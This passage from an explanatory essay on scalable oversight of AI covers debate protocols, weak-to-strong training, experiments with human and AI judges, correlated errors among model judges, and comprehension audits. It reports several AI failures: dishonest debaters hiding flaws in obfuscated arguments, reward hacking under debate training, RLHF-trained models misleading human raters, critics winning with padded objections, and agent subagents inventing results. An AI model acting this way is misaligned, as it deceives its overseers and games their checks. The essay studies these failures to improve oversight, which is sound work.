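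### A flaw that neither side can find

Alice could also hide a false step where Bob cannot find it. Suppose she claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but not which, so he will probably challenge a true one and lose.

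Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen in debate experiments without anyone planning them.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the flaw. Their debate works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, gives her answer, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely the claim is to be true.
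2. Alice divides the claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims to pursue and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right and loses in proportion to it if she is wrong. In the example, Bob can say that each range has a 90 percent chance of containing no factor, and that exactly one range contains one. If Alice picks a range at random and says 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. She also earns nothing for her opening answer, because Bob gave it no chance of being true.

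They prove that Bob can hold his own on average against any dishonest Alice, using about as much computation as she does. An honest Alice can also win, but she must know the answers to her smaller claims, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all hold has ρ = 100. If exactly one of those steps always fails, and each is equally likely to be the one, then each step is 99 percent likely to hold but the conclusion is always false.

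The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a smaller payoff when her argument is more fragile. Her average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of times the debaters divide the claim. With *d* = 3, that minimum is 1/256 when ρ = 4, but 1/100,000,000 when ρ = 100. A training process could hardly detect a reward that small. Prover-estimator debate therefore suits a conclusion with many independent supports better than a long mathematical derivation, which a proof checker handles well. The method will reject some true claims in order to avoid accepting false ones.

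An early version of the paper had a flaw in its definition of stability, which the main theorem relied on. Three of the authors found and corrected the flaw, and the July 2026 version gives the new definition.

### Critics and students

Assisted critique is simpler than a full debate. One model gives an answer, another points out possible flaws, and the judge checks them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions earlier work in which critiques written by AI models helped people find mistakes in summaries and code. The models also invented some problems, so the judge must be able to tell real flaws from imaginary ones.

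In weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues studied in 2024, a weaker judge labels many examples and a stronger model learns from the labels. The training doesn't improve the judge, but the model may end up more accurate than the judge because it already knows a lot about the subject and can find the pattern behind imperfect labels.

Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Suppose she judges 1,000 dosing formulas and mislabels 20 percent of them at random. In any large group of similar formulas, about 80 percent of the labels are right, so a student that learns the usual label for each group can do better than she did. But if she always approves formulas that treat infants as small adults, the student will probably learn that pattern too, and more labels from her would only reinforce it.

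### Hiding the story from the judge

Until recently, researchers had few AI systems that were better than people at tasks worth supervising, so they imitated a stronger system by giving debaters information that the judge could not see. Irving and colleagues did this with images of handwritten digits. Their judge, a small image classifier, recognised 59.4 percent of digits from six pixels chosen at random. They then had an honest and a lying debater take turns revealing the pixels, with the liar committing to one digit at the start. The honest debater won on 88.9 percent of images, where winning an image meant beating all nine possible lies.

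Most experiments with language used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran short debates between people and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues got better results with strong human debaters who could see a story hidden from the judge, but not with GPT-4 as the debater. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is correct half the time.

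Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Each debater could write several versions of an argument and submit the one that another model rated most persuasive. A program checked the debaters' quotations against the story. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. When judges heard from a single adviser instead, they were less accurate with stronger advisers, because they agreed with them more often whether the advisers were right or wrong.

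In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

This difference matters when debate is used on technical work. A judge who has not read a story lacks facts, which she can understand once a debater quotes the right sentence. The editor already has all eleven pages of the derivation but lacks the skill to follow it, so quoting page six will not help her. Irving and colleagues admitted in 2018 that such experiments replace "thinks better" with "knows more". Success with hidden stories therefore shows that debaters can reveal relevant facts, but it is much weaker evidence that they can make up for a judge's lack of skill.

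### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues tested judges that could see the whole task but were worse at it than the debater. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 percent of the puzzles alone, while the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5 percent. The debater gave an answer and defended it, and a critic gave reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. The judge then decided whether the answer was correct.

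Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In those pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted also fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those two pairs also checked the answers much less often once a critic had given its assessment, and treated its disagreement as testimony.

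Letting the debater and critic answer each other made no measurable difference. One good critique was enough, which favours assisted critique over a full debate. This may not apply outside programming, where a critic can refute a wrong program by giving a single input on which it fails, and a judge can follow that input through the code. Many objections to a dosing formula can't be proved so briefly. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule.

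Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by an average of 6.3 points but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 points. An editor who cannot follow a derivation may find a joint answer easier to use. But it also removes her best warning sign, disagreement between the advisers, since two systems that share a mistake will agree quickly.

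### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they already wanted to hear. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues tested this with claims about COVID-19, using some judges who accepted the scientific consensus and others who doubted it. They found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. When a single adviser disagreed with judges who accepted the consensus, the judges' accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 percent. Debate helped these judges most, but it also made the doubters less overconfident.

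*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger series of experiments, with 507 people and several AI models as judges. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and did not depend on a text hidden from the judges. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one. About half the people started with a false general belief about the topic.

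| Judge | What the judge read | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The human result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. The debate group began well below 50 percent, the score expected from guessing, so guessing again would have raised its score to about 50. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too few to show that 57.6 percent is better than guessing. Another group rose from 52 to 63 percent after reading a debate and then discussing it, though the discussion added nothing to the gain. This second result makes luck a less likely explanation, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

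The more confident judges were right more often. Carro and colleagues combined the people who judged alone with those who went on to discuss the debate, and found that 61 percent were right after reading it. Among the roughly one in four who were at least 85 percent confident, 75 percent were right. An overseer could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else.

The fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy may have been due to chance, but Gemma's was too large for that. Adding more AI judges to a panel did not significantly improve its accuracy either. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent, mostly because panels with a correct majority settled on the wrong answer. But deliberation raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent for panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models.

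These experiments gave true and false advice equally often. In practice, a judge usually expects an AI system to be right, which creates a different bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a chatbot was usually but not always correct, and gave each of them four questions on medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language. The chatbot's answer was right on three of the four. People were right 55 percent of the time before talking to it and 71 percent afterwards. They would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had accepted every answer it gave.

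According to the published counts, people ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong, or 38 percent, but wrong on about 18 percent of those it had got right. The chatbot had got three times as many questions right as wrong, so people lost more correct answers than they gained. At the same rates, people judging a chatbot that was right 95 percent of the time would score about 80 percent, 15 points lower than if they had always agreed with it.

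That comparison is a little unfair to oversight, though, because a judge who always agrees with a good system will score well but catch none of its mistakes and tell its developer nothing. If the mistakes are dangerous, finding 38 percent of them may be worthwhile even with some false alarms.

Half of these people first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was not clearly better (73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others), but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers had not planned to test that difference, so the result needs repeating. In another experiment, people checked a model's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues re-examined an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI model did better than people or the model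 alone. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest, a strategy that will stop helping once models know everything the judges know.

### Training against the judge

The debaters these judges faced were not learning from the verdicts. During training, a system gets many chances to discover what a judge will accept, and it may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

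*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen and colleagues, reports an early, favourable test of debate training on 433 questions from QuALITY. Training raised a debater's success rate against other versions of itself from 31 to 67 percent, and the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a model to produce the answers itself. The model attempted hard mathematics problems, and a smaller Google model that could solve about 67 percent of them alone judged its work. The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued against the solution and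 earned the remaining share.

The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent without the critic and then fell, even as its rewards kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and held up for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without it and training on the true answers. The version with the critic also used a learning rate four times lower and spent half its training on the critic, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, though it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

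In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length, as readers of padded NeurIPS reviews had. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated objection. They think a debater will learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless developers restrict it. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026, accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

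Kenton and colleagues could see when accuracy began to fall because every mathematics problem had a known answer. A developer who trained a system to write dosing formulas for infants would have no known answers to check against, and would see the rewards going up but not whether accuracy was falling.

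## Where does the comparison between referees and overseers of AI hold, and where does it fail?

A developer who trains a system to write dosing formulas for infants is in much the same position as the journal editor, because neither can check the answers directly and both need other reasons to trust them. The editor's referees trained in different places and have careers to protect. Their field has a record of producing drugs that work, and they have time to read eleven pages. These reasons are often weaker than they look, but the developer may not have them at all for trusting an AI system.

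### Different companies, similar mistakes

A second AI's opinion, like a second referee's, adds much only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Choosing models from different companies does much less to ensure this than one would expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even if they came from different companies. The comparison with random picking probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people fall for them too.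 Also, if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on an answer that counts as a mistake.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

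Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on what a panel of such judges is worth. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ between pairs, then

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families. In the first test the correlation φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. In the first two tests the judges decided how one sentence relates to another, in the third which of two explanations is more plausible, and in the fourth which of two chatbot answers is better.

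| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

When all nine judges agreed in the first test, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

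A bigger panel does not solve this. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the first three tasks and still got about two effective votes by this measure. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate models with weaker ones that made different mistakes raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would supply 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the first three tests, about twice as many as the models. But he simulated those panels by drawing answers at random from 100 people, so his simulated judges shared no teachers or habits. Two pharmacologists from one department could be much more alike. The "correct" answer in those tests was the majority view of the 100 people, and a third of the questions were ones on which they disagreed most, so some of the models'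 shared mistakes may be defensible readings.

One of the more alarming figures should be discounted more heavily. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Because the outcome is the same for every forecaster, two people who independently answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

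Even with these discounts, the models' errors overlap a lot, so a developer should not expect to gain much from adding a fifth model to a panel.

### Something to lose

An expert who misleads people can lose her job, her licence or her reputation. This risk protects an editor less than it might seem, because usually only the editor knows who wrote a bad report. But a model has no career to lose, and its training often rewards it for answers that people approve of. The closest human parallel is an expert witness whom lawyers pick because juries like him, except that training repeats this selection many thousands of times.

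In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's judgments of a model's answers. After training, people approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. People also accepted wrong answers 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead. The models were small, though, and the judges had only three minutes for a reading question or ten for a program, so people with more time might have done better.

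Later work found a similar pattern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that this kind of training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80 percent, while misleading language also became more common. On questions about politics, the increases in misleading language were fairly small, roughly 4 to 10 percent depending on the type.

The company that makes a model does have a reputation to lose. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. But customers can only complain about what they notice, and a wrong figure for how fast infants clear a drug is much harder to notice than flattery.

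### Six days on an unpublished question

Goldman thought that people have reason to trust an expert on claims they can't check if she has a good track record on claims they can. With people this is usually sensible, because human abilities tend to go together in familiar ways. Someone who can run hundreds of experiments will normally know when a dataset is too small to settle anything. It is much less clear that the same holds for AI systems.

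In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. The researchers gave each paper's central question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

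They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including fixing faults in rented machines, which nearly all of the researchers' collaborators had expected them to fail at. Their science was much worse. The agents started with reasonable ideas but dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the failures as findings. One tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Anyone who had judged the agents by their engineering would have trusted their conclusions too much.

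Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, but newer models might do better.

The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. How good their own reviewer was is hard to judge, because both papers were bad and it might have rejected a good one too.

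This check on AI research is more demanding than peer review because the reviewers had spent months on the same question and knew it better than the author did. But it only works on questions that people have already answered, so a developer who wants AI to answer new ones will have no such reviewers.

### Tests that a referee would not sit for

In some ways an AI system is easier to check than a person. An editor cannot get two fresh opinions from one referee, because the referee remembers the first, but a developer can ask a model the same question a hundred times while changing the authors' names or the order of the arguments. If the answer changes, the model is responding to something other than the science.

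A model's consistent answers are less informative, because it can make the same mistake every time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that, on one test, votes from the same Qwen3 model correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. For the smallest of these models, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

Developers can also plant errors on a scale that no journal could. The largest *BMJ* trial gave each reviewer at most three doctored papers. A developer could take a thousand sound formulas, change each one so that it treats infants as small adults, and count how many the model approves. This test assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they think hiding one from a capable model is becoming infeasible.

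Referees never learn what authors tried and abandoned, and logs help with this old weakness of peer review. Kirgis and colleagues could see that one agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. They also found five cases in which subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates work, had invented or misreported results, all of which the main agent had caught. A journal would be unlikely to learn of similar incidents in a human team.

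Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can search that text for signs of cheating or doubt. This helps only if the text reflects how the model reaches its answer. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than before, so developers may be losing some of this advantage.

Researchers can even inspect a model's internal activity while it works. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that does this. It had been almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On models that had become misleading through ordinary training, it did no better than chance. Later methods may have improved on this, but success at catching deliberately trained sabotage is not enough evidence that a detector will catch misleading behaviour that arises unintentionally.

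### More output than anyone can read

All these tests and logs are useful only if someone has time to examine the results. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied code review in open-source projects run by 224 AI organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output grew by 183 percent. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of the earlier rate on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 percent on other changes.

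Multiplying output by the comment rate gives about as many comments as before, or slightly more, spread over nearly three times as much code, so these figures do not suggest that reviewers have become lazy. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of changes. AI companies may review their own code differently, but one OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

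Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that human review becomes empty under these conditions, even if the law requires it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people oversee high-risk systems and be able to detect problems. Proper review is possible only if

number of items × time needed per item ≤ reviewers' time available

Suppose a hospital's reviewers have 120 hours a week and need six hours to check a dosing formula properly (the figures here are invented). They can check 20 formulas a week. If one in ten is unsound and the reviewers catch 80 percent of those, they catch 1.6 bad formulas a week and miss 0.4. An AI system then sends them 60 formulas a week, so they spend two hours on each and catch only 40 percent of the bad ones. They now catch 2.4 a week and miss 3.6. The hospital sees its reviewers catching more errors than before, while nine times as many get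 through. The reviewers still sign every formula, and they will probably be blamed if a child is harmed.

Hiring more reviewers only delays the problem if output keeps growing at a steady percentage. At 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the problem by 2.6 years. Naito would therefore limit how much material enters review, using features that anyone can count, such as a submission's length. However, output won't grow at the same rate forever, and he admits he has not calibrated his model against real institutions.

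His argument is about places such as patent offices and journals, where anyone can submit work and the editor doesn't choose how much arrives. An AI company decides how many agents to run, so it can always keep their output within what its staff can review, if it is willing to do research more slowly.

One reply to Naito is that weak review may be acceptable if the AI system makes fewer mistakes than people do. He answers that what matters is the total number of serious failures, which can rise with volume even as the error rate falls. But if those 60 formulas replace doctors' guesses, the hospital should also count the harm the guesses would have done. Another reply is to let AI systems review the extra work. Naito objects that somebody must then verify the reviewer, and the evidence on shared errors strengthens that objection.

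### Testing the people instead

A better reply is that overseers don't have to read everything, as long as somebody finds out when they have stopped understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it, much as in a thesis defence. Those people get short notice and may not use AI to produce their answers. No one person has to know everything, but for each important aspect somebody must be able to explain the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its choices.

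If the team failed the audit, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the auditors confirmed that the team had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything. Teams could appeal, and companies could not punish individuals for a failed audit.

Auditing a random sample takes less work than auditing everything. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand only 5 percent, the same 17 audits have a 58 percent chance, and reaching 99 percent would take 90 audits. Random audits would therefore catch a general decline in understanding but could easily miss one dangerous experiment. The prospect of an audit may also make people check more carefully, as Bodkin and colleagues expect from earlier research on accountability.

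These audits would enforce Hardwig's condition that a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence. That condition is too strict where a machine can check the result, as Lean can check a formal proof. Most research has no such checker, and a team that cannot explain its own experiment cannot credibly vouch for it.

Nobody has tried comprehension audits at an AI company. Auditors would need expert knowledge and deep access, and they might depend on the companies they judge for money or access. The auditors would not ask staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can do that reliably yet.

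A team can also understand its work and still be wrong. It could pass by explaining clearly that its dosing formula assumes infants clear the drug as adults do. The auditor would have to know enough about infants' kidneys to object.
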